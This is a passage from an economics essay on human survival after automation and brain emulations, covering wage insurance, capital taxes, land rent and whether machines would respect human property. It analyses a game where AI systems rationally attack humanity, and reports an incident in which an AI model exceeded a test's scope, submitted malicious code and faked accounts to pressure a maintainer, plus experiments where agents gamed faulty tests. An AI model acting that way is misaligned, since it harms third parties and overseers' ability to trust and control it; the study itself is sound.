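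He has since designed a form of insurance for people who can spare only a little money. A fund buys shares, bonds and real estate around the world and splits each unit into two tickets. One ticket becomes the whole unit if machines suddenly take most jobs by a set date, for example if labour force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The other becomes the whole unit if that doesn't happen. Workers buy the first ticket, and investors who think the danger is remote buy the second. Exactly one of the two will pay out, so their prices add up to the price of the unit. The fund already holds the assets it owes, so it can't go bankrupt if everyone claims at once.

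If the risk is 1% a year, Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year. That buys a single payment of $30,000, which is plenty if the economy then doubles every month. At a return of 45%, the worker would need a payout of about $66,000, for a premium of $660. At 5%, the payout would be about $493,000 and the premium nearly $5,000. The scheme therefore costs least in the fast transition that Hanson expects. A slow transition might not trigger a payout at all, since a fall in employment spread over fifteen years would miss the ten-year limit. Hanson adds that regulations may forbid selling such tickets to workers, and that he has not persuaded anyone who worries about AI to pursue the idea.

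### Taxing ems and machines

People who bought neither shares nor insurance could still live on tax revenue. A tax of one cent an hour on a trillion ems running around the clock at human speed would raise about $88 trillion a year, or $11,000 for every human alive. Employers would have to cover the tax, because ems would earn only enough to keep running. If that wage were $0.57 an hour, the tax would raise it to $0.58, and somewhat fewer ems would exist.

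Hanson notes that this tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich if each em counts as a person. He also warns that an especially heavy tax could turn ems against the humans who live on it, and doubts that governments would be good at identifying who had lost out.

Universal payments would need a rule about who qualifies. *Superintelligence 17* explains that if each new mind receives resources from a common pool, the population grows until each share is small. At $0.50 an hour, running an em costs about $360 a month. If ems could collect a public income of $1,000 a month, anyone who made a copy and kept the surplus would gain $640 a month. Governments could limit the payments to biological humans, or require whoever makes a copy to provide for it.

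Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. They argue that inequality from capital used to correct itself because extra machines raised wages. Full automation would remove that correction, and the rich would get further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Even with equal tax rates, saving rates and returns, Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives all income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

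The tax has to be global because capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital doubles every month, the same shift takes less than three weeks, which is hardly enough time for governments to coordinate a response.

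Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Capital can take all income while labour keeps some value only if each extra machine always earns more than its yearly loss in value plus the return savers require for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete quickly. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% however many machines exist. Albrecht thinks accumulation is more likely to stop at some point, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income. But he holds the number of workers fixed, which he says rules out starvation from the start. His model is therefore little reassurance about ems, whose wages fall because their numbers grow.

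His objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest in fewer machines, so workers will have less equipment and earn less. A global agreement stops capital from moving abroad but doesn't make anyone save. This is a good reason to tax capital cautiously while most people still live on wages. The objection is much weaker once wages are too low to live on, because people then lose little if wages fall further, and they gain whatever the tax pays them.

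Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption, or something in fixed supply such as land. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, shared out equally, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone, though ownership would still become more concentrated. They also consider taxing natural resources, which nobody can move abroad, but object that these earn only about 5% of world income. That is too little to hold down inequality, but far less is needed to keep people alive. Five percent of world output is already about $700 a year for every human, and it would pass $10,000 after output doubled four times if the percentage held.

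Starvation could be prevented even if efforts to prevent extreme inequality failed completely. Trammell has suggested elsewhere that full automation might lead to more redistribution, since governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. According to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the tech analyst Ben Thompson doubts that property law would stay stable if AI became that powerful. If it didn't, neither shares nor tax-funded payments would be a dependable income.

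### Public funds

A government can also give people capital before they need it. One proposal quoted in *Superintelligence 17* would have the state buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with a lock-up period to stop people from selling at once and spending the money. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so $20,000 each would cost some $80 billion a year. The weakness is that a scheme that began next year would give nothing to a 50-year-old driver and would take decades to cover most adults. A national fund that held shares for everyone and paid an equal dividend would cover the driver from the first day, but the state would have to buy a large stake while shares were still affordable.

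Both kinds of fund leave out people whose governments are poor. More than half of the world's personal wealth is in the United States and China, according to UBS's *Understanding the forces shaping wealth today* (2026). In Hanson's scenario, ems would crowd into a few cities. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because cheap labour is what attracts investment to them now. A farm labourer with no shares, in a country with no em city to tax, would depend on money from foreigners, even if sending it took only a little of the foreigners' income.

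## Whether humans could keep land that machines could use

When investments double every month, $4,000 can cover spending of $2,000 a month forever, but only if prices stay the same. If the cost of living also doubled every month, each month would take $2,000 of today's money, so the $4,000 would last two months and fifty years would require $1.2 million. Ordinary savings are therefore enough only if machines don't bid the prices of things a human body needs too high. To see whether they would, we can assume for now that the courts enforce every land title.

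### Moravec's squeeze

In his book *Robot* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that superior robots would displace humans "in a completely free marketplace". Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until humans could not afford to live. Moravec compared this to the fate of South America's marsupials. Ten million years ago, marsupials populated South America, which was separated from North America by sea. When land joined the continents, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective bodies and nervous systems, displaced almost all of the marsupials in only a few thousand years. The software engineer Bill Joy quotes the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

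Robots could displace humans in this scenario without wanting them gone. A robot steelmaker bids against its rivals for electricity, and a household that needs the same electricity has to match the price.

Moravec thought markets would be less free than that. He thought governments could use taxes to support humans very comfortably, perhaps for a long while. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he calls the robots "mind children" and says people can probably arrange a pleasant retirement before fading away.

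The comparison with marsupials also leaves out property. Marsupials didn't own their land, so better-adapted rivals could take their food. A robot company that obeyed the law would have to buy land from its human owners, who could refuse to sell. Moravec (1993) had made the same point himself in *The Age of Robots*, where he wrote that a firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but owners remain "unless they sell out".

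Hanson doubts that ems would want most of the land. He writes that they could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not care enough to do so, beyond securing energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. They would need very little room. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would suit a body two millimetres tall, and the Earth would seem far larger to it than it does to a human. In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of slightly bigger ems could live in one high-rise building, with plenty of room for all, if it had enough power and cooling.

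Hanson is probably right about living space. But Moravec's robots also bid for matter and energy, which Hanson excludes from his claim. Energy matters most for farmland, because a wheat field collects sunlight.

### What a field is worth to a machine

Suppose one person's food takes 0.2 hectares of cropland, roughly the world's cropland divided by its population. Suppose also that sunlight there averages 200 watts per square metre, counting nights and winters. The field then receives 400 kilowatts. Solar panels that covered all of it and converted 20% of the light would supply 80 kilowatts.

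Hanson's 1994 article describes an em with a body 7 millimetres tall that runs about 260 times as fast as a human on about 16 watts. A field that supplied 80 kilowatts would power 5,000 of these ems, which could do as much thinking as 1.3 million people. Planted with crops, the same field feeds one person, whose body runs on about 120 watts.

Most of these assumptions favour the machines. The 16-watt em needs mechanical computers built on the scale of molecules, which nobody can make yet. The calculation assumes no gaps between the panels, no losses in batteries or cables, and no energy used for cooling. Cloudy countries also get much less than 200 watts per square metre. But worse hardware doesn't close the gap. If a machine needed a kilowatt to do one person's work, the field could still run 80 of them. Crops do badly in this comparison because only about 0.03% of the sunlight becomes food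 that somebody eats.

The ems' owner could buy electricity elsewhere, so the number of ems does not directly set the price of the field. A solar company would pay rent only out of what it had left after paying for panels, batteries and upkeep. The field would produce about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If the company had half a cent left from each, it could pay up to $3,500 a year in rent. A farmer who had been paying $80 would have to match that and recover the difference from growing one person's food.

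Even half a cent may be too much while there is spare desert. The economist David Ricardo explained rent as a field's advantage over the worst land in use. If a nearby desert is just as sunny and nobody else wants it, the field's only advantage to a solar company may be a shorter cable. Farmland would then be fairly safe from solar panels until the good desert ran out.

### When cities would need distant land

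A billion 16-watt ems would use 16 gigawatts. They might fit in one building, but at 40 watts per square metre their solar panels would cover 400 square kilometres, an area that could feed 200,000 people if used as cropland. A trillion ems would need 400,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than the area of Germany. The world has perhaps 20 million square kilometres of desert, so an em economy of the size Hanson describes could run entirely on land that hardly anybody farms.

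Twenty million square kilometres of desert is 50 times what a trillion ems need, but 50-fold growth takes fewer than six doublings. If energy use doubled every month along with output, panels would fill the deserts in under six months and cover all ice-free land, including farms, within nine. Energy use could grow more slowly than output, because hardware can become more efficient, and Hanson suggests that slower ems could run much cooler on reversible computers, which waste less energy. But even if energy use doubled every three months, the deserts would be full after about 17 months, which is within the one or two years he expects the era to last.

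Hanson's ems could therefore be indifferent to farmland at the start of their era but need it badly by the end. Nuclear power would reduce that need, because a reactor takes up far less land than solar panels of the same output. It would not reduce the heat that the ems' machinery gives off.

Moravec expected robot companies to leave good land alone because, once they had no human staff, they would look for cheap sites, including places that people find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote. He expected high taxes on Earth to then push their larger projects into space, where sunlight and asteroids are plentiful.

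However, rapid growth on Earth makes space a less attractive investment. If money invested on Earth doubles every month, an asteroid mine that takes two years to deliver has to return nearly 17 million times its cost to be worth building. Investors would exhaust almost every opportunity on Earth first. Moravec's route off the planet works better in a slower economy, but even then it may not protect humans permanently. In *Superhumanism*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt reports Moravec's view that the machines in space would use up the matter and sunlight around them, outgrow the machines on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet too.

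Demand for materials and cooling could affect particular places much sooner than demand for energy. A company has to mine copper where the copper is, and a city that needs cold water has to draw it from somewhere. Where the law lets people trade water rights separately from land, a city could buy the rights to most of a river's water, and a farmer downstream would still own the field but have no water to irrigate it.

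AI systems might spread out more than ems. Hanson's ems crowd together because they want to meet without delays. A data centre that works on one problem for a week can be anywhere with cheap power, so its owner has less reason to put it in a city and might choose a desert, or flat farmland beside a river and a power line.

### Rent when the supply of land is fixed

Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, expect that very fast growth could continue only until it runs into limits such as land or energy, which have not held growth back much in recent times. Land would then be the scarce input again, as it was in farming economies. Because factories can make more machines and workers but not more land, landowners would collect rent from everyone else.

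Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, puts this into a small model that treats humans and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α · (A_h · L_h + A_m · L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the fixed supply of land and energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how productive each kind is. Under competition, the owners of T receive a share α of all output.

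Suppose α is 0.05, close to natural resources' current share of world income, and machines multiply total labour by 1,000. Output then rises about 700-fold. Landowners still receive 5% of it, so the rent on each field also rises about 700-fold. The wage for a given amount of work falls by 29%. A worker who used to spend 5% of her pay on land would now need fifty times her new pay to rent the same land.

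These numbers depend on land's share of income staying at 5%. The share could fall if machines found good substitutes for land, such as compact reactors, and could rise well above 5% if they did not.

The model also shows why the fifty-year budget of $1.2 million is probably too high. If only 5% of a person's $2,000 a month goes on land, only that $100 has to keep pace with the economy, and the rest could stay at today's prices. The person would then need about $64,000 to live for fifty years. That is still sixteen times $4,000, and more than many people own.

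In the general version of the model, Korinek lets machines go on improving and finds that the number of humans falls towards zero, except in three cases:

- Humans own everything and machines own nothing.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that go into human necessities.
- Machines depend on some product that requires human labour.

Hanson's claim that ems would not care about distant land resembles the case in which machines have no use for the inputs humans need. But that case requires machines to have no use for those inputs at all, and Hanson makes an exception for land used to supply energy, so it would no longer hold once the deserts were full. Because ems and AI systems can be copied, there would be no lasting need for human labour, at least if either can do whatever a human can.

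However, humans may not need to own everything. In the single-good version of the model, the rent on a tenth of the land would grow along with output, so people who kept that tenth could support more humans over time. Humans disappear only if machines also come to own nearly all the land. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests that machines could acquire it legally because they are more productive and more patient. They would earn more, spend a smaller share of their income on anything but growth, and keep buying land.

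According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider one future in which rich humans enhance themselves and another in which autonomous machines separate from humanity. In both, the more productive group gains a growing share of scarce resources and most ordinary humans fall below subsistence. Ordinary people could therefore lose their land to enhanced humans as well as to machines.

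### Owners, tenants and people who buy food

A landowner can refuse a bid, however high it is. If a woman owns her farm outright and grows her own food, she can turn down a solar company's offer of 700 times what she paid for the farm and still feed herself. A higher offer only increases the amount of money she gives up by refusing.

Her neighbour, who rents an identical farm, has no such choice. When his lease ends, the landlord can let the land to whoever pays most, so even an excellent farmer could lose it to someone who wants it for solar panels.

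Most people are in his position when it comes to food, including many who own their homes. The owner of a city flat still has to buy bread. The price of bread has to cover the rent of the field where the wheat grew, so when solar companies bid up fields in general, the flat owner pays more or the farmer stops growing wheat. Even the woman with her own farm probably buys fertilizer and fuel, which become more expensive if machines compete for energy. To be fully protected, she would need her own power supply and water as well as soil.

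Better technology could reduce the land that each person needs. If a factory could turn electricity into food at 5% efficiency, feeding one person would take 2.4 kilowatts, or about 60 square metres of solar panels instead of 2,000 square metres of crops. Somebody who owned 0.2 hectares could then lease 97% of it to machines and live on the rest, but a person without land would still have to outbid the 150 ems that could run on those 2.4 kilowatts.

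In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson discusses the fear of being outbid by richer neighbours. When cars replaced horses, people who preferred working with horses could expect lower wages. The horses did far worse, because most could no longer earn enough to cover their feed. They had only their labour and owned no pasture, so their owners had little reason to keep them. A human with no property and no support from others would be in the same position, but one who owned a field would not.

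Hanson also points out that people with different tastes make better neighbours. If they prefer mountain views, their wealth raises the price of a sea view less. By that reasoning, ems might be worse neighbours than AI systems because they would have human tastes, although they could enjoy sea views in virtual reality. Tastes matter much less for energy, since a machine can use electricity whatever its goal.

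If people's survival is in danger, Hanson's answer is that they should save modestly now and that their property should be secure later. That works for people who put some of those savings into land, or who own enough shares to keep up with rising rents.

### How owners could lose land anyway

Property taxes could force owners to sell even if they refuse every offer. Many governments already tax land on its market value, which would reflect what a solar company would pay even if the owner only grows potatoes. Suppose a family lives off ten hectares worth $150,000 and pays 1% of that value in tax each year. If the price rises 700-fold, the yearly bill goes from $1,500 to just over $1 million.

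The family could pay the tax by leasing part of the farm to machines. The fraction it has to lease is the tax rate divided by the rental yield (a year's rent as a percentage of the land's price). At a yield of 5%, that is a fifth of the land, and the family keeps eight hectares. But buyers who expect prices to keep rising will accept a low yield. If the yield falls to 1%, the rent from the whole farm only just covers the tax. A family that also owned shares could use those to pay the tax, but one that owned only the farm would have to stop growing its own food.

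*Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek, 2021) points out that a tax on increases in land prices would not reduce the supply of land. But families who had never sold any land would still owe the tax, even though the increase had given them no cash to pay it.

Debt is dangerous mainly because wages could collapse before land prices take off. The owner would then miss payments, the lender would sell the house at the old price, and someone else would gain from the increase. An owner who kept up payments on a fixed-rate mortgage would benefit from rising land prices, since the debt would shrink relative to the property's value. A variable rate would be worse. If rates rose to match investments that double every month, a $300,000 mortgage would cost $300,000 in interest in the first month.

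Other owners will sell because they want to. If 2% of the remaining human landowners accept an offer each month, 62% will still own their land after two years. Over a longer period heirs matter more, because they may not share their parents' attachment to the farm. If one heir in ten sells in each generation, humans will still own about a third of the land after ten generations. They would rarely buy any of it back, because they would have to pay what it is worth to a machine.

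Selling land could make sense for the owner, who might receive enough to live on for life. But each farm that stops growing food makes food slightly more expensive for everyone who has to buy it, and individual sellers have little reason to consider this.

This weakens an argument in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. The reply says that robots could not make trillions of copies of themselves without human approval if humans owned the raw materials. That is true, but the owner of an iron mine would be approving only the sale of some ore at a good price, not the trillions of robots, and the people who buy bread would have no say.

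Korinek's 2018 proposals include a "human reservation", which would give humans restricted property rights. Owners might, for example, be allowed to farm the land, live on it or rent it to other humans, but not to sell or lease it to machines. This would protect tenants and food buyers as well as owners, because machines could no longer bid for the land. Taxes on the land would also stay low, because its market value would depend only on what other humans could pay. However, owners would lose the chance to become very rich by selling to machines.

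Reserving all of today's cropland would take about an eighth of the ice-free land. This would be a small sacrifice for a machine economy that doubled every month, which would run out of land only about six days sooner. But once the machines had filled the rest, the reserved cropland would be the only large area of good land left, and they would have more reason than ever to want the restriction removed.

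## Why emulations or AI systems might respect human property

A reservation would protect humans only if courts upheld their title to the land. In an economy of trillions of ems or AI systems, machines might hold most of the posts in the courts and the police, and they could probably take everything humans own if they agreed to do so. Hanson thinks they would leave human property alone, for reasons that don't depend on whether they like humans.

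### Sharing a legal system with the strong

*Seek Peace, Not Values* responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was neutral about their existence. Hanson points out that people already live in peace with strangers whose values they don't share. He argues that trade, contracts and treaties depend very little on sympathy, and work when each side can predict how the other will behave, translate its language, make commitments and monitor important acts.

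Ems would need courts and property law to deal with one another. A lender who pays for a new copy's hardware would want a court that can make the copy repay, and rival clans would want someone to stop them from stealing one another's computers. Humans who used the same judges and land registry would be protected by institutions that ems already maintain for their own sake. An elderly widow who could not fight off a robber has safe savings today for much the same reason, since stronger people need banks and police too.

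Ems could try to shut humans out of the courts, but Hanson argued in a 1994 essay that this might frighten other ems, who could fear being excluded next. Many groups in a society could take over by force if they coordinated, yet they rarely try. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, for example, they would have to wonder whether blond people would be killed next week, and who would follow them.

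The less humans own, the weaker this deterrent needs to be. Suppose humans own 2% of all wealth, and ems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Every em becomes about 2% richer. If the seizure adds more than two percentage points to the chance that an em's own group will later lose everything, that em's expected loss is larger than its gain. If humans own only 0.1%, an added risk of one in a thousand is enough to make the seizure a mistake. A shrinking share therefore gives humans some protection. The temptation is greatest at the start of the em era, when humans own nearly everything, though ems are also at their weakest then.

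All this assumes that ems would see the robbery of humans as a precedent for robbing ems, which they might not. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent, took all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not collect debts from imprisoned merchants, so foreign traders grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The damage spread well beyond the victims, as Hanson would expect, but it did not stop the Inquisition, which kept the proceeds while others bore most of the cost.

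Hanson's comparison with short people also assumes that revolts are hard to organise. Copies of one em might trust each other enough to plot together in a way that short people cannot. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that related ems could form superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson expects humans in an em economy to be in roughly the same position as retirees today. Rich countries have millions of retirees who own substantial property and could not defend it against the young, yet societies rarely kill them and take their savings.

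Some of the reasons today's workers have to respect retirees' property would not apply to ems and humans. Retirees are the workers' parents, and most workers expect to retire themselves. Ems will never become biological humans, though many could become retired ems. Hanson suggested in 1994 that an em might go mad, or gradually lose its ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years take less than four months, so the first ems could reach that point within a year.

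A worn-out em could slow down instead of ending. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an em that costs $0.50 an hour at human speed costs $500 an hour at 1,000 times that speed. If it slowed to human speed, the money for one fast hour would pay for about six weeks of retirement. Like humans, it would then live on its savings in a world moving 1,000 times faster than its thoughts. Slow retirees and humans would both want stable politics and courts that enforce old contracts, and any working em who planned to retire would have some reason to want the same.

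Competition might leave few retirees, however. In the same essay, Hanson expects selection among ems to favour those who think losing a copy is not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Such selection also seems likely to weed out spending on pensions for worn-out workers. Clans might still fund retirement if the prospect of it made younger copies work better. Otherwise, humans would have few retired ems as allies.

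Humans could also try to buy loyalty in advance. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. A farmer, for example, might set up a trust that paid an em law firm every month while she was alive and still held her land. If courts enforced such contracts consistently and for everyone, later generations would hesitate to break them, for fear that other contracts would no longer be honored either.

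Chalmers's ideal was an AI that provably has benign values and can only build successors that share them. Hanson thinks contracts are far easier and safer than the controls such a proof would require, though he accepts that they aren't guaranteed to work in every scenario. The farmer's trust could fail, for example, because the law firm has a financial reason to stay loyal only while its fees exceed what it could gain by betraying her, and that gain rises with the price of her land.

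### Living apart and thinking slowly

Hanson's optimism depends on ems and humans being closely integrated. In 1994 he noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have separate cultures, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted ems to live and work among humans and to trade and borrow through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, the seas or the attic. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that the two groups should play down the difference between "them" and "us", so that natural alliances include members of both, and that their shared institutions should formally treat both groups as similarly as possible.

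The baseline in *The Age of Em* meets few of these conditions. Humans live far from the em cities, and the typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as they do, so even brief contact is very slow from the em's point of view:

| Event in human time | How long it feels to a typical em |
|---|---|
| waiting one minute for an answer | 17 hours |
| a one-hour dinner | six weeks |
| a 30-day deadline in court | 82 years |

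Ems and humans would find it hard to stay friends. An em could slow down for dinner with a human, but her colleagues would be six weeks ahead of her afterwards. A clan could keep one slow copy to stay friends with a human family, though that copy would have little say in what the fast ones did. The first ems would remember human parents and children, but after one calendar year at full speed, those memories would be a thousand subjective years old.

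Shared courts would be awkward too. If both sides had 30 days to answer a claim, a human would have 43 minutes if the court counted in em time, and an em would wait 82 subjective years if it counted in human time. The court could make special rules for humans, but that is the kind of formal difference Hanson wants to avoid. Humans could instead hire fast em lawyers. At $0.57 per subjective hour, 100 hours of legal work would cost $57 and take six minutes. But while a client spent five minutes reading a letter from her lawyer, he would go unsupervised for more than 80 hours of his time.

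Shared finance would survive separation best, because humans and ems can own parts of the same company without meeting. Such ties may encourage peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But a share registry records who owns what, so a new law could cancel biological humans' shares and leave ems' shares untouched. Common ownership would deter ems from passing such a law only if they feared it would weaken their own contracts.

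The closest present-day parallel may be foreign investors, who live elsewhere, have few friends in the country and usually can't vote there. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments still enforce foreign companies' contracts, and seldom tax them so heavily that those rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of doing business with them. Humans in an em economy would be like foreign investors with little new money to invest. By Hanson's argument they would still have some protection, but without the social ties he considered important, it would depend almost entirely on ems' fear of setting a precedent.

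### A game between humans and AI systems

Parts of this case are weaker when the workers are AI systems. An AI system has no retired parents, and its owner can delete an old model without paying it a pension. An AI system also can't sue, because the law treats it as its owner's property. In 1994 Hanson wrote that it might be especially unwise to treat ems as property, and added in a footnote that a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

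Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, develop that idea as a game. They assume AI systems that can plan, whose goals partly conflict with human goals, and which are strong enough to threaten humans but cannot be sure of beating them. The owner of such a system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the state would back the owner. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while an AI attack means permanently disabling humanity. The payoffs are illustrative:

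| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Threatening the AI with punishment makes no difference, since it already expects humans to switch it off.

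Humans could grant the AI a right not to be deleted while still making it work for them. Suppose this gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for both sides to prefer the arrangement, which is impossible. An AI might also expect humans to break a promise that requires them to give up so much.

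Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in exchange for computing time. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side would do best to take what the other offered and give nothing back. With a court, an honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, while breaching gives 2. A successful attack gives 5,000 but ends all trade, so each side gains more from peace once it has made 1,667 honest trades, which total 5,001. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

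This sum treats a trade years from now as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would, in general, only increase the number of trades required, but if either side is too impatient, no number of trades is enough. If they trade once a day and money invested elsewhere earns more than about 24% a year, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000 now. At the 45% growth rate in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the series is worth about 2,950, and if investments double every month, it is worth about 130. The figures depend on invented payoffs, but in a fast-growing economy, trade with humans would have to grow too, or an attack would become the better option.

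Peace is one stable outcome of the repeated game, but mutual attack is another, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, giving something up to show that they intend to cooperate.

They would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, because a population that quickly outnumbered humans could weaken the incentives for peace. Their proposal would therefore restrict the copying that makes an economy Malthusian. They also treat all AI systems as a single player, which they think may be realistic if the copies share identical goals. Hanson's argument from precedent instead assumes many rival groups, each afraid of being robbed next. If AI systems were all copies with the same aims, they would have no reason to fear that robbing humans would set a precedent for robbing one another.

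### When humans have only land and capital to offer

Humans can trade repeatedly only if they continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein hope this will be labour. If an AI wanted only to discover prime numbers and chips were scarce, it might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If energy were scarce, it would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Salib agreed in an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that any work AI systems offered people might pay too little to live on.

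Humans who live on their investments would have only land and capital to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that this trade could keep the peace only until those resources had changed hands. Leasing them instead would bring in regular rent that could grow with the economy. However, an AI that seized a leased field or factory could keep using it without paying rent, whereas an AI that killed human workers would lose their labor.

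Emulations or AI systems would still have a reason to avoid a violent takeover, because it would destroy resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources. An AI that owned 98% of everything and was certain to win would end up with 80% of the original total, so it would do better to let humans keep their 2%. That protection lasts until a takeover destroys less than 2%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could deliberately make a takeover more destructive, for example with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips. This might protect owners who had nothing left to sell, but it would protect them less against a gradual change in the law, which destroys hardly anything.

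If both sides can foresee that trade will soon end, they have a reason to fight before it does. An AI that expects humans to attack next year would rather attack this year, and humans can reason the same way about the AI. Salib told Filan that people should be "medium worried" about trade leading to war. He thinks the scheme can work if both sides believe profitable trade might continue indefinitely, but this is hard to believe if hardware keeps getting cheaper and humans have only property left to offer.

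### How current AI agents treat rules

All these arguments assume that machines would respond to laws and penalties much as people do. No experiment has tested this assumption for property law, but researchers have observed how current AI agents behave when little prevents them from breaking a rule.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could obtain a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. At the time, AISI ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off (AISI, *Incident Report*). The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of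 the UK AISI cybertesting incident*). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026), but the attempt caused no harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make attacks rarer, although newer Claude models attacked less.

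The model faced no fine, lawsuit or loss of property, so the incident is weak evidence about whether legal penalties would deter an AI. It is stronger evidence against the hope that an AI would leave human property alone simply because it could recognise theft as harmful. It also raises a difficulty for Salib and Goldstein, who think AI systems with rights should keep records and cooperate with monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring could become harder when models give invalid justifications for their actions.

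Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines how rule-breaking starts and spreads, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. In the first experiments, agents received programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault, but the instructions forbade cheating by writing code to pass it.

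When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round (133 of 408), before seeing their teammates' work. Vaid attributes the gap to a sentence that only the teams received, under which a solution counts as accepted once it passes the tests that agents can see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 44% cheated (30 of 68).

Cheating also spread by example. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

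Hanson argues from precedent that one group's crime would alarm the others into defending the law. Vaid's experiments cast doubt on this, because agents that saw a teammate break a rule tended to break it too. Gaming a faulty test is much less serious than stealing land, since it took nothing from anybody, and the only sanction in the shared record was rejection of the code. But if AI systems reacted to the theft of human land in the same way, courts would have to do more than refuse to recognise the thief's title, because rejecting one agent's cheat did little to prevent the next.

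## How quickly emulations could come to seize human property

Bryan Caplan argued in 2016 against Hanson's hope that ems would leave human property alone. Any one generation of ems might be very unlikely to take it, but humans would live through so many em generations that one of them could easily do so. For ems who run 1,000 times as fast as humans, two thousand years pass in two calendar years. A society that robbed its richest minority once in two thousand years would seem a safe place to invest, but ems who did so at that rate could rob humans within two calendar years.

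### Caplan's calculation

In Econlib, Caplan supposed that each em generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the chance per calendar year is around 40%. That is correct if a year contains 100 generations and each one is a separate gamble. Humans keep their property only if all 100 leave it alone, so

chance of seizure in a year = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

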